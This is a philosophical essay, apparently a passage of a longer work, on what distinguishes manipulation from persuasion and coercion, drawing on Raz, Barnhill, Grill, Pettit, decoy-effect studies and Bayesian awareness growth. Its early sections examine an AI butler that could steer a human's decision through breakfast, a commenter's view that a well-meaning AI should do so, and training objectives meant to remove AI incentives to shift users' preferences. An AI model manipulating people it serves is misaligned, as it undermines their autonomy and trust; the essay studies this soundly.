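4. The incident as it happened, except that we know he would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge.
5. The same as the fourth, except that someone deliberately gave him porridge in order to determine his decision.
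6. The incident as it happened, except that a man with a gun forces him not to pass on the report.

Armstrong says he doesn't know what Petrov really had for breakfast. The first and third versions differ only in what we know, and it would be strange if Petrov's freedom depended on what someone else knew about him. The fourth version is more unsettling because we know both his decision and what caused it. Still, Petrov had to eat something or go hungry, and either would have affected his decision. Armstrong calls the fifth version manipulation and the sixth coercion.

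If porridge guarantees that Petrov keeps quiet and eggs guarantee that he reports the launch, then serving porridge instead of eggs gives *M* its maximum value of 1, whether the cook is plotting or has run out of eggs. What Petrov would have done after each breakfast if he had been more obedient, or more afraid of war, is also the same in the fourth and fifth versions. If only the fifth is manipulation, then we can't define manipulation by comparing probabilities, however detailed the comparison.

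Armstrong's solution concerns how the influencer chooses. He imagines an AI butler that has to give Petrov breakfast and knows what each breakfast will lead to. Keeping the butler ignorant would be foolish, and it can't avoid influencing Petrov, since sending him to work hungry would have consequences too. So Armstrong proposes a kind of indifference, in which the butler should know how its actions affect Petrov's decision but ignore that influence when choosing what to do.

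### Knowing the effect without acting for it

To apply this proposal, we need to know when someone acts for the sake of an effect, and it isn't enough to know that he stands to gain from it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) conclude that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation by an AI system. A system may never act on an incentive it has, and one with random initial settings could, by an extremely unlikely fluke, behave in a highly manipulative way without any incentive to do so. The first point also applies to people, since a cook could long for peace and still serve porridge only because it is Tuesday. The second is less convincing here, because on Armstrong's view a fluke would be like the fourth version of the story, and so not manipulation.

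Foreseeing the effect isn't enough either. Carroll and colleagues cite Henry Ashton's basic definition, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. The cook who longs for peace could meet all four conditions on a Tuesday. A better test is whether he would switch to eggs if the effects were swapped and eggs would keep Petrov quiet. If he would, he is choosing breakfast for its effect on the decision. Carroll and colleagues suggest, similarly, that an AI system that adapts its behaviour to keep up its influence on a person seems to be planning that influence.

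Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn a similar idea into a rule for training AI systems. They pick out a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's preferences, that the system should not use as a means to an end. The system then scores each action as if that part would turn out as it would under some default action. The delicate part may still change, but the system gets no credit for changing it.

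Suppose the butler gives eggs 3 points, porridge 2 points, and Petrov's silence 100 points. An ordinary butler scores porridge at 102 and eggs at 3, so he serves porridge. Under this rule, the butler scores both breakfasts as if Petrov would do whatever he does after the default one. If the default is eggs, Petrov reports the launch, so porridge scores 2 and eggs score 3. If the default is porridge, Petrov keeps quiet, so porridge scores 102 and eggs score 103. Eggs score higher in both cases, so the butler serves them.

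In one of their examples, a person blocks the short path to a melting ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. The agent they propose takes the long path for a reward of 1. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the proposed agent takes the short path, so it can respond to the facts without causing them for its own purposes.

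The second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows a limit of the approach. They simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who by assumption become more interested in whatever topics they see. Removing the system's incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a related criticism in *Counterfactual control incentives*, and researchers who work with this notion of incentive agreed in reply that a system may influence something as a side effect even if it has no incentive to control it. This is the right result for Armstrong's proposal, because side effects can be harmful without being manipulative.

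Several commenters on Armstrong's post doubted that indifference is what we want. One imagined giving a child what looks like a water gun but fires a chemical round. The child freely pulls the trigger, but you are responsible for any deaths, and the better you can predict them, the worse your act is. The commenter is surely right about responsibility. A butler that serves eggs knowing that a nuclear war may follow is hardly excused because eggs are the better breakfast. But you can be to blame for what you knowingly let someone do even if you didn't manipulate them into doing it.

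Another commenter thought that an AI with good values *should* serve the porridge. Armstrong agreed that saving the world is a clearly positive case, but said he still values some degree of non-manipulation. These views don't really conflict, because the butler could be manipulating Petrov and be right to do so, like the interrogator looking for the bomb.

A third suggestion is a stronger objection to the proposal as a definition. The butler could take its influence into account but explain to Petrov what it knows about breakfast, so that he can resist the effect if he doesn't endorse it. The commenter thinks this would make the butler less manipulative, though there are limits to how much a very intelligent AI could explain. If so, how manipulative the butler is depends partly on how it influences Petrov, and not only on why it chose that influence.

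Rational persuasion raises the same difficulty. The doctor shows his patient the evidence because he hopes it will lead her to choose the operation, and he would switch to different evidence if he thought it would convince her better. By the standard of indifference, he is in the same position as the cook with a plan, since each picks his act for its effect on someone's decision. So acting for that effect can't separate manipulation from persuasion, even if it separates both from accidental influence. The problem with the porridge seems to be that it has no bearing on whether missiles are in the air. If the butler knew of a fault in the satellites and told Petrov about it over breakfast, the butler would also be speaking to influence his decision, but it would be persuading him.

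## Does manipulation narrow a person's options or structure them?

In the last two versions of Armstrong's story, a cook and a gunman each keep Petrov from reporting the missiles. The gunman attaches a terrible penalty to one of Petrov's options. The cook leaves both options as they were and changes how Petrov decides between them. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

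Raz's test would be convenient, because it is usually easier to find out whether someone has taken away an option than what went on in another person's head. It also classifies most of the doctor's methods plausibly. His threat is coercion because it interferes with his patient's options, while his false statistic and his guilt trip are manipulation because they leave both treatments available and affect how she chooses. But the test doesn't count it as manipulation when he has the clinic stop supplying the tablets, since he removes an option without threatening anyone and his patient may decide quite sensibly about what is left.

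You can influence a choice by narrowing the options, which means removing one or attaching a penalty to it. You can also structure the options by changing their order, the default, the wording or the alternatives around them, while leaving every original option open. Raz says that manipulation never narrows options. Under his test, whether structuring them is manipulation depends on whether the arrangement perverts the way people decide.

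### The man on the water tower

An example from Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper, which Noggle quotes at length, suggests that narrowing a person's options can be manipulation. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him. He says he has had another terrible fight with his wife, and that if the clinic turns him away he will get drunk, brawl and end up in an emergency ward or jail. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to let him in. Half an hour later he returns with some policemen, who have talked him down and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight, and the clinic admits him.

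Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith had manipulated both the policemen and the admitting officer. Smith deceived the policemen, who believed they had prevented a suicide. But he didn't deceive the officer, and had even announced what he was going to do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the admitting officer is a psychiatrist who isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him at the police's request. There is nothing wrong with how she decides, since anyone who reasoned perfectly in her position would also have admitted him.

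Someone who agrees with Raz could say that Smith manipulated only the policemen and merely outmanoeuvred the psychiatrist. Noggle suggests that we might think otherwise because people who change a situation to get their way usually disguise what they are doing, and we may confuse the manipulative disguise with the manoeuvre itself. This explanation doesn't fit Smith very well, because he told the officer his plan. But the story still involves some deception, which may be affecting our judgement of the rest.

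We can take the deception out. Suppose Smith sits on the tower and truthfully tells the police that he has no intention of jumping, but won't come down unless they take him to the clinic and ask it to admit him. They have other calls to answer, so they agree. Smith still seems to have manipulated his way into the clinic, though it is less clear that he manipulated the psychiatrist.

### Arranging a choice so that you win

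Politicians have many ways to get what they want without changing anyone's mind. In his 1986 book *The Art of Political Manipulation*, the political scientist William Riker called this "heresthetic" and described it as "structuring the world so you can win". His examples include splitting the opposition, redrawing electoral districts and choosing the order of votes. In one example, the chairman of an aviation club arranges the club's votes on which planes to lease so that his favourite will win.

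Three voters and three options are enough to see how the order of votes can have this effect. Suppose the voters rank the options like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

They vote on two options at a time, and the winner then faces the remaining option. Everyone votes sincerely, for whichever of the two she ranks higher. A beats B, because voters 1 and 3 prefer it. B beats C, because voters 1 and 2 prefer it. But C beats A, because voters 2 and 3 prefer it. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, so the result depends on where the chair starts:

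| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The option left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who wants A only has to put B against C first. He hasn't misled anyone or removed any option. An option drops out after the first vote only because the voters reject it.

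The chair's power doesn't depend on the voters failing to think ahead. If the first vote is A against B, voter 1, who likes C least, could foresee that A would go on to lose to C. She could then vote for B, which would go on to beat C. But even if all three voters look ahead in this way, the chair can still get any result he likes by choosing the order. Starting with A against B now leads to B, starting with B against C leads to C, and starting with A against C leads to A.

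He probably hasn't manipulated the voters, though. When they vote sincerely, each of them answers every question as she would have in any other order. Noggle points out that redrawing electoral districts is similar, since it changes the result without changing anyone's decision. He contrasts it with a wrecking amendment, which makes a bill so unappealing that its own supporters vote it down. Smith's stunt is like the amendment, because it gets the psychiatrist to do something she had decided not to do.

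Perhaps we should say that the chair manipulated the vote, in the sense that a government manipulates its currency. The club's members could still object. Noggle suggests that setting an agenda may seem manipulative when someone uses what was meant to be a clerical job to take power he has no right to. That complaint is reasonable, but it is about the misuse of an office and has little to do with how anyone's mind works.

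### Changing the situation and changing the mind

Several writers have distinguished two forms of manipulation, one that influences someone by changing her situation and one that influences her by changing her mind. The sociologists Donald Warwick and Herbert Kelman called these "environmental" and "psychic" manipulation in 1973. Their work influenced Faden, Beauchamp and King, who made a similar distinction in their 1986 book on informed consent.

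The philosopher Claudia Mills draws much the same line in a 1995 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. She says an influencer can change, or propose to change, the external features of someone's choice, or can try to alter its internal features. She admits that some writers would call both manipulative, but she prefers to reserve the word for some of the morally problematic cases of the second. This is close to Raz's view. Because Mills presents it only as a preference about how to use a word, it is hard to refute, but it gives people who call Smith manipulative little reason to stop.

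Barnhill thinks this line is in slightly the wrong place, because people often change a situation to affect someone's mind. In one of her examples, you bake cookies before an open day at the house you are selling, knowing the smell will make visitors more inclined to make an offer. You have changed the situation, but you are relying on a response that the smell gives them no good reason to have. Barnhill calls this manipulation of a person. She contrasts it with manipulation of a situation, in which you change things so that the ideal response is the one you want.

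Barnhill's example of the second kind is a disagreement about a camping trip. Your partner wants the family to go and you don't. While you are still discussing it, your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and you agree to go rather than disappoint them. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, but she says she has no single account that covers both kinds, and she sets the camping trip aside.

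The camping trip is a bigger problem for Raz than the water tower is. Your partner doesn't deceive you, and you may be right to give in once the children have got their hopes up. Your partner has simply made saying no a worse option. If your partner had asked the children privately and told you they were keen, you would have learned the same fact, and it would have been a good reason to go. The manipulative part is calling out to them in front of you, which makes their disappointment your doing if you refuse. So it looks as if someone can manipulate you by narrowing your options without interfering with your reasoning.

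### Emotional blackmail

Emotional blackmail is hard to place on either side of the line. Suppose Irving, who wants to stop Tonya going back to her partner, makes it clear that he will end their friendship if she does. By Mills's criterion this changes her situation, because she can no longer go back and keep Irving as a friend.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this classification as odd. In Shakespeare's play, Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello wrongly suspicious. Irving seems to tamper with Tonya's mind at least as directly as Iago tampers with Othello's. Yet a test like Mills's appears to classify emotional blackmail as changing the situation and the handkerchief trick as changing the mind, even though Iago is the one who moves a physical object.

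Mills could accept this result. The handkerchief leaves Othello free to do whatever he could do before, while Irving's threat narrows Tonya's options. But the threat also affects how she weighs those options. Irving has chosen this penalty because she dreads losing him, and the dread may keep her from considering everything else she ought to be thinking about.

Unlike Irving, a friend might take away the same option without trying to frighten Tonya. This friend has watched her suffer for years and can't bear to watch it again. She tells Tonya, truthfully and with regret, that she will have to stop seeing her if Tonya goes back. This sounds more like an honest warning than emotional blackmail. The difference remains even if Irving is quite ready to carry out his threat, because he made up the condition to influence Tonya, whereas the friend is telling her about a limit she really has.

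Not everyone will accept this, since people disagree about real ultimatums too, and the friend may also hope her words will keep Tonya away. But both of them narrowed Tonya's options, so that can't be the difference between them, if there is one.

### Nudges and desserts

Structuring has had more attention than narrowing, mostly because of nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea and recommend that governments and employers use nudges to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager who wants people to eat well can put the healthier food at eye level. A surgeon can tell patients that 90% of people survive an operation rather than that 10% die, and evidence shows that this makes patients more likely to choose it. The two descriptions are equivalent, and the patient is free to refuse either way.

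Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, argues that nudging has more in common with removing options than Thaler and Sunstein allow. He uses "nudging" for designing the context of a choice and "jolting" for designing its content, which means adding or removing options. Jolts can also change what people prefer among the options that remain. If a furniture shop removes its sofas, he says, the customer's choice becomes a choice of armchairs.

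Grill works this out with an imaginary cafeteria that serves six desserts, from A, the healthiest, to F, the least healthy. A customer who sees all six takes F. The cafeteria's director can change her choice in several ways:

| What the director does | What the customer takes |
|---|---|
| Leaves the six desserts as they are | F |
| Puts E in a more prominent place | E |
| Adds G, which is obviously even less healthy | D |
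| Removes A and B | C |
| Removes F | B |

He suggests a plausible explanation for each result. G might make her think about her health. She might want the least unhealthy dessert on offer, as long as it isn't too dull, and once A and B are gone, that is C. With F out of sight, she might have more willpower left.

When the director removes A and B, the customer loses nothing she would have eaten, but she now chooses differently. Raz distinguishes coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which changes how she forms her preferences. In this case, the director changes how the customer forms her preferences by interfering with her options.

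Structuring a person's options can also narrow them. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges preserve freedom because people can avoid them with little effort or expense. Grill replies that even small burdens count, and that many of them can add up. If every organisation sets its defaults to suit the typical person, someone with unusual tastes may have to opt out of one arrangement after another.

In another of Grill's examples, a ranger has to put a hut at the start of two mountain paths, one safe and one dangerous with a slightly better view. The hut can go in only two places. In the first, it hides the safe path, and ten absent-minded walkers take the dangerous one without meaning to. In the second, it blocks the dangerous path, so the one walker who really wants the view has to make a long detour. The first position structures the choice and the second narrows it, but narrowing seems much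 better. Grill also imagines a map and a warning sign at the entrance, and with those in place it would be strange to call the ranger manipulative for choosing the second position.

### The decoy effect

Grill's customer is imaginary, but psychologists and marketing researchers have studied a similar effect in real people since the early 1980s. The decoy effect, or attraction effect, occurs when adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it most resembles. Suppose a shop sells one television for $350 with a picture quality of 5.5 out of 10, and another for $503 with a quality of 8. It then adds a third for $339 with a quality of 3.5. Hardly anyone should want the third, since it is much worse than the first and only $11 cheaper. But it may make the first look like a bargain and draw customers away from the $503 television.

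One explanation is that people compare rates of exchange. If one car gets 25 miles to the gallon and costs $25,000, and another gets 35 and costs $35,000, you pay $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon when you choose the second. If the dealer adds a third that gets 36 and costs $42,000, the next mile per gallon costs $7,000, and the second car starts to look like good value. The comparison may be persuasive, but it gives you no new information about the first two cars.

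For a long time the decoy effect had a reputation for being large and reliable. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested it in 38 studies. They randomly assigned people to choose either between two options or among the same two and a decoy. They suspected that the effect depended on describing everything in numbers, so in some studies they gave one group numbers and another group pictures. For gambles, they showed the chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. For televisions, they gave either a rating of the picture or a photograph of it. These are the shares of people who chose the option that the decoy was meant to help:

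| Choice | Numbers, without and with the decoy | Pictures, without and with the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | 14% and 28% | 24% and 26% |
| Gambles, second study | 21% and 37% | 34% and 35% |
| Televisions | 33% and 57% | 53% and 35% |

The decoy worked every time when the options were presented with numbers. When they were presented with pictures, it had no effect on choices between gambles and seemed to make people less likely to choose the television it resembled. The television result fell just short of statistical significance and didn't recur when about 4,000 people answered a similar question online.

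Frederick and colleagues found the decoy effect in four of five comparisons that used only numbers, and in two of five that combined numbers with a picture or a description. They found it in none of the 27 studies in which people could taste, touch or see at least one of the relevant qualities, or read about it in words. When they offered people cherry and grape drinks, adding a watery grape drink reduced the share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%. They also repeated a classroom study of magazine subscriptions in which a decoy had raised the share of students choosing the more expensive subscription from 43% to 72%. When they ran it with 256 picnickers, the share was 26% without the decoy and 23% with it.

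Later results are mixed. *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (2022) reports no evidence of the effect among recommended options in a large field experiment on a flight-comparison website. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) discuss a 2021 study that found no effect when people chose between films by their titles. But they found a robust effect in their own experiment, where people chose between apartments. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs.

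For ordinary shopping, the best evidence comes from *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain. Devine and colleagues looked at pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings from drinkers. People favoured one of the pair more often when it was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale, but the change in preference was only about 1%. Devine and colleagues inferred which wines were on sale from other customers' purchases in the same shop that day, and nobody assigned wines to shops at random, so other differences between the shops may explain some of the change.

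The decoy effect is therefore probably real, but much weaker in shops than on a page of numbers. This matters for judging how much harm decoys do, but less for defining manipulation, because a definition has to cover attempts that fail. If a shopkeeper stocks a terrible television purely to make another one look good, many people would call that manipulative, whether or not it works. Another shopkeeper might offer the same televisions in the same arrangement, but stock the terrible one because a few customers want the cheapest set they can get.

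### The argument that some arrangement is unavoidable

Someone has to decide what goes at eye level in a cafeteria. Even a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to give one of them first. Some defenders of nudges conclude that deliberately choosing an arrangement isn't manipulative, because any arrangement will influence people.

Riker defended the aviation club's chairman in a similar way. When a group's preferences form a cycle, there is no single answer to what the group wants, so the chairman "could not have constructed an outcome-neutral agenda". Riker also asks whether it isn't odd to expect a man to act against himself.

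The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He notices a rival for the job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for bumping his rival off the train.

The reply refutes the general argument, but the comparison is a little unfair to nudges. Jones's shove would be just as wrong on an empty train, and it makes his rival miss the interview, whereas the surgeon's patient can still refuse the operation. In a closer comparison, Jones would have to stand somewhere and would choose a spot that hides the map from his rival. The rival could still get off at the right station, but Jones could hardly defend himself by saying that he had to stand somewhere.

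Grill accepts the argument only in a modified form. Some influence may be unavoidable, he says, but *intended* influence can be avoided. A designer could choose between arrangements at random, or consider only their cost and appearance. Grill doesn't think this would make the result neutral, though. An arrangement that nobody intended still affects people, so leaving it alone needs as much justification as changing it.

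Grill also doesn't think it is wrong in itself to arrange people's surroundings to influence them. If you have two warning signs for a power station and put up the one more likely to make people careful, you do nothing objectionable. Grill is discussing what is permissible, and a permissible act can still be manipulative. But it would be very strange to call the warning sign manipulative, even though whoever chose it deliberately structured a choice.

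His point about neutrality also bears on Riker's defence. If no agenda is neutral, the chairman can't be at fault merely for choosing one that isn't, but it doesn't follow that he may choose any agenda he likes. Noggle makes this objection about electoral districts. No map is uniquely correct, but shutting out a group of voters is still less legitimate than representing them in proportion to their numbers.

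### Is either one necessary or sufficient?

Manipulation doesn't have to narrow a person's options. When Cheney manipulates Bush by flattering him, Bush can still choose any policy. Narrowing someone's options isn't always manipulation either. Cody narrows Valerie's options when he demands her money or her life, but that is coercion. Narrowing would still not be sufficient if we excluded coercion and required the influencer to narrow the options on purpose, in order to affect what the target does. Parents who lock up the whisky before their son's party meet both conditions without manipulating him.

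Structuring a person's options isn't sufficient for manipulation, as the warning sign shows, and it isn't necessary either. A doctor can manipulate a patient by inventing a statistic, without changing the order of the treatments, the default or the number of alternatives. Defining manipulation as either narrowing or structuring options doesn't help much, because flattery and lies needn't do either, and the definition would still wrongly include the locked cupboard and the warning sign.

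We could stretch the idea of structuring to cover these cases, as Ware's definition seems to do. His example of "structuring" someone's alternatives is withholding information, which Noggle observes affects how the target chooses but not the options themselves. If we use the word this broadly, we return to Raz's idea of perverting the way people decide, without explaining what perverts it.

Raz was right that interfering with options isn't what makes an influence manipulative, but he seems to have been wrong that manipulation never interferes with them. The partner who calls out to the children and the friend who threatens to leave both make an option worse. Anyone who keeps his definition has to classify these cases as something other than manipulation, and it isn't obvious what, because neither is serious enough to be coercion.

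The doctor who stops the supply of tablets is harder to judge, and it may depend on what he tells his patient. If he admits what he has done, she can accuse him of abusing his control over the clinic, and she may call him manipulative in the way that Smith was. If he lets her assume that there was never an alternative, he is also influencing what she believes she can choose. He could have done that without stopping the supply, by leaving the tablets in the cupboard and telling her that there weren't any.

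## Can persuasion change what a person takes to be available?

A doctor has tablets that his patient could take instead of having an operation, but he tells her that there aren't any. She could still get them if she asked the right person, but she no longer thinks she can, and that may be enough to make her agree to the operation.

This suggests another way to tell manipulation from persuasion. Perhaps persuasion changes which of their options people prefer, while manipulation changes which options they think they have. The doctor who shows his patient the evidence helps her judge which of two treatments suits her better, and she still knows she can have either. The doctor who lies about the cupboard makes her think she can have only one.

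### Actual, believed and considered options

A person's actual options are what she could in fact choose, and her believed options are what she thinks she could choose. Her considered options are the believed options that she takes seriously when deciding. These can all differ, as they might for this patient:

| Option | Could she choose it? | Does she think she could? | Does she take it seriously? |
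|---|---|---|---|
| The operation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tablets in the cupboard | Yes | No | No |
| A drug trial that closed last week | No | Yes | Yes |
| No treatment at all | Yes | Yes | No |

An influencer can work on any of these sets. If the doctor stops the supply of tablets, he changes her actual options whether or not she notices. If he tells her he has none, he changes her believed options. If he remarks that only cranks refuse treatment, he might keep her from considering refusal, even though she knows nobody can force her to have treatment.

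### Pettit on control and advice

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of control comes close to this suggestion. His 2008 paper *Freedom and Probability* starts from an idea much like Dahl's, that you have some control over a person's choice if you make her more likely to choose as you want. Pettit objects to such control when it impairs her capacity to choose, removes an option, replaces an option with a penalised version, or misleads her about such things. Sincere advice also raises the probability of a choice, but Pettit thinks it leaves her "can-do" assumptions alone. If she could think "I can do that" of each option before the advice, she can still think so afterwards.

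In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit says that attaching a penalty to an option X replaces it with a different option, X-minus, if the person choosing minds the penalty. A reward adds X-plus to her options without replacing X, because she can turn the reward down. He also says that someone misrepresents an option if he misleads her about its "availability or character". This applies even to an option she doesn't prefer, since closing off any of her options makes her less free.

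Pettit is defining a lack of freedom here, and people can lack freedom without anyone manipulating them. In one of his examples, all the doors are open but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will. Pettit says the doorkeeper controls the choice even if he never touches a door. Similarly, a doctor might be ready to hide the tablets from any patient who leans towards them, but then meet a patient who wants the operation anyway. By Pettit's standard the doctor controls her choice, but he hasn't manipulated her, because he hasn't done anything to her.

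We could still borrow Pettit's contrast between control and advice, and define manipulation as influence that works by changing what someone thinks she can do. But we would have to decide how finely to describe her options. Suppose the doctor falsely says that the tablets usually fail. His patient still thinks she can have them, so if we ask only which treatments she thinks are available, the lie changes nothing. Pettit can object to the lie because it misleads her about the character of the tablets. To follow him, we would have to say that she used to think she could have tablets that usually work, and now thinks she can only have tablets that usually fail. But then a doctor who says the same thing truthfully also changes what she thinks her options are, so neither way of describing them lets us distinguish the lie from the truthful advice.

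### Honest advice about what is possible

Even if we keep the simpler description and count only what is available, sincere advice often changes what people think they can do, and this may be why they asked for it. A pharmacist might tell the patient that another clinic stocks the tablets, or a specialist might tell her that she can't take them because of her kidneys. The drivers who hear that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk lose an option they thought they had, but nobody has manipulated them.

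Pettit could reply that the person who warns the drivers hasn't closed the road. The drivers were wrong to think they could get through, so the warning removes only a false belief. Perhaps he needs the weaker claim that sincere advice leaves *true* can-do assumptions alone. This seems a fair defence of his view of freedom, but it doesn't help the definition we are testing. Under the weaker claim, the honest adviser and the liar both change what people think they can do, and the difference between them is whether what they say is true, as with the shop assistant who says there are only blue shoes.

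Even the weaker claim isn't quite right. A pharmacist relying on an old catalogue may sincerely tell a patient that nobody makes her tablets any more. The patient now wrongly thinks she can't have them, but the pharmacist has made a mistake and hasn't manipulated her.

Persuasion can also make someone stop considering an option that he knows he has. Suppose a man plans to have his increasingly forgetful father sign over his house before the rest of the family hears about it. He thinks of this as sensible tidying up. A friend asks how he would explain the plan to his father on one of his father's clearer days. The man imagines the conversation and says, "I couldn't do that." He still could, since the papers are in his desk, but he has stopped weighing the plan against the alternatives because he now thinks it is morally out of the question.

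Now suppose he is thinking about a care home, and his sister doesn't want to pay for one. Whenever he mentions it, she says only a monster would put his own father in a home. Eventually he stops thinking about care homes, and if anyone suggests one he says, "I couldn't do that." The friend seems to have persuaded him and the sister seems to have manipulated him, yet each got him to drop an option on moral grounds. The difference seems to be in how they did it. The friend drew his attention to something about the plan, while the sister made him afraid of being a monster.

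### Imagination and new reasons

It may not be possible to separate a change in someone's options from a change in her preferences. Bernard Williams's account of deliberation in *Internal and external reasons* makes the two hard to separate. He argues that a person has a reason to do something, in what he calls the internal sense, only if doing it would serve some motivation she has. He counts loyalties, projects and habits of emotional reaction as motivations, as well as desires.

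Finding out what you have reason to do therefore involves more than finding the means to a fixed end. You may have to fit two aims together by doing one thing before the other, or work out which of two conflicting aims matters more to you. You may also have to decide what would count as getting what you want. Williams gives the example of someone who wants entertainment and has to think of what would make an evening entertaining. By thinking in these ways, people discover reasons they hadn't seen before. They can also lose a desire once they have a more concrete idea of what satisfying it would involve, and Williams says "the persuasions of others" can help them get this idea. He adds that "the imagination can create new possibilities and new desires".

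Suppose you are looking for something to do tonight, and a friend describes an evening she spent at a greyhound track. You have always known about the track but never thought of going. By the time she finishes, you want to go. She has added the track to the options you consider and changed what you want. It would be artificial to say she did only one of these, since you started considering the track because she made it sound like fun.

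Williams's account also explains what is wrong with hiding the tablets. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he takes for gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief, but he has no reason to drink it. Someone can also have a reason she doesn't know about. Williams thinks the fact she is missing has to be fairly close to her situation, because otherwise we would say only that she would have a reason if she knew. A patient who wants to avoid surgery, and whose doctor has suitable tablets in his cupboard, seems to have a reason to take them. The doctor hides this reason from her by lying, and a pharmacist who tells her about the tablets reveals it. Both affect her decision through her beliefs about what she can have.

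Whether someone is offering a reason may depend on the listener's motivations. Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insist he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If he could not come to a decision to join by deliberating from any of his existing motivations, Williams thinks Owen has no internal reason to join, and Williams doubts that there are reasons of any other kind. In that case his family can't show him a reason he has overlooked, though they might still pressure him until he feels he can't refuse. If Owen did care about the family's honour, the same speech about his ancestors could be ordinary persuasion.

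### Learning of a new possibility

In the standard Bayesian account of learning, a person divides her confidence among a fixed list of possibilities. When she learns something, she crosses out the possibilities it excludes and scales up her confidence in the rest so that it again adds up to 1. This account doesn't cover hearing of an option for the first time, which adds a possibility to the list. In an example from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013), Columbus could plan for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but he couldn't have included the discovery of a new continent among the possible results. Economists call adding possibilities to the list "growing awareness".

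Karni and Vierø propose that when the list grows, the old possibilities should keep their probabilities in the same ratio to one another. Suppose a patient thinks that the operation is the best treatment for her with probability 0.6, and that the tablets are best with probability 0.4. Then she hears of a third treatment, and thinks that it is best with probability 0.5. This leaves 0.5 for the other two, so she multiplies each of their old probabilities by 0.5:

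| Treatment | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Tablets | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Third treatment | not on her list | 0.5 |

The operation is still one and a half times as likely as the tablets to be best. The rule doesn't determine how much confidence she should have in the third treatment, only how she should divide the rest between the other two. If she later rules out the third treatment, ordinary Bayesian learning returns her to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why Karni and Vierø call their rule "reverse Bayesianism".

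Karni and Vierø derive the rule for new consequences from an assumption about preferences. Roughly, if two actions differ only in what they lead to in the old possibilities, discovering new possibilities shouldn't change which action a person prefers. They treat new actions separately because each old possibility must then be split according to how the new action would turn out. The patient's example follows the more general form of the rule that philosophers have discussed.

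The example shows that an honest adviser can greatly change a person's confidence in a choice just by mentioning another option. The pharmacist says nothing against the operation, but telling the patient about the third treatment halves her confidence that the operation is best. The rule also suggests a way to defend Pettit's claim about advice. Perhaps an honest adviser can add to a person's options as long as he doesn't change how she compares the old ones, while a manipulator does change this. This would fit the shopkeeper who stocks a terrible television to make another one look better than its rival.

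But honest information about a new possibility can also change how the old ones compare. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* makes this its main objection to the rule. In one example, you see your partner, who told you she would be working late, going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now think an affair is less likely, relative to their just being warm friends, than you did before. The ratio between two old possibilities has changed, and there is nothing irrational about it.

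The same could happen to the patient. Suppose the third treatment is a newer kind of tablet, and she realises that nobody would have developed it if the old tablets worked well. She might then give the new tablets a 0.5 probability of being best, the operation 0.4 and the old tablets only 0.1. She now thinks the operation is four times as likely as the old tablets to be best, although the pharmacist has told her only the truth.

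A defender of the rule could say that the patient first adds the new tablets to her list, keeping the old ratio, and then learns something about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson find this reply artificial, because the second step would be spontaneous learning that is hard to explain. Their objection seems stronger in the case of the party, where a possibility merely occurs to you, than in the case of the tablets, where the patient draws a conclusion from a new fact.

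Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, raises a problem that the two steps don't solve. You are about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. You should still give heads 0.5, and divide the other 0.5 between the lion and Stonehenge. But the rule requires heads and the lion to stay equal, so if you give Stonehenge any probability, heads must fall below 0.5. Steele and Stefánsson limit the rule to cases in which the new possibility isn't evidence for one old possibility over another, but Mahtani shows that even this version gives the wrong answer about the coin.

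Roussos (2024) responds in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that we need a theory of how people revise their list of possibilities before we can say how they should spread their confidence over it. In the coin example, it matters that Stonehenge is another kind of tails and not a third way for the coin to land.

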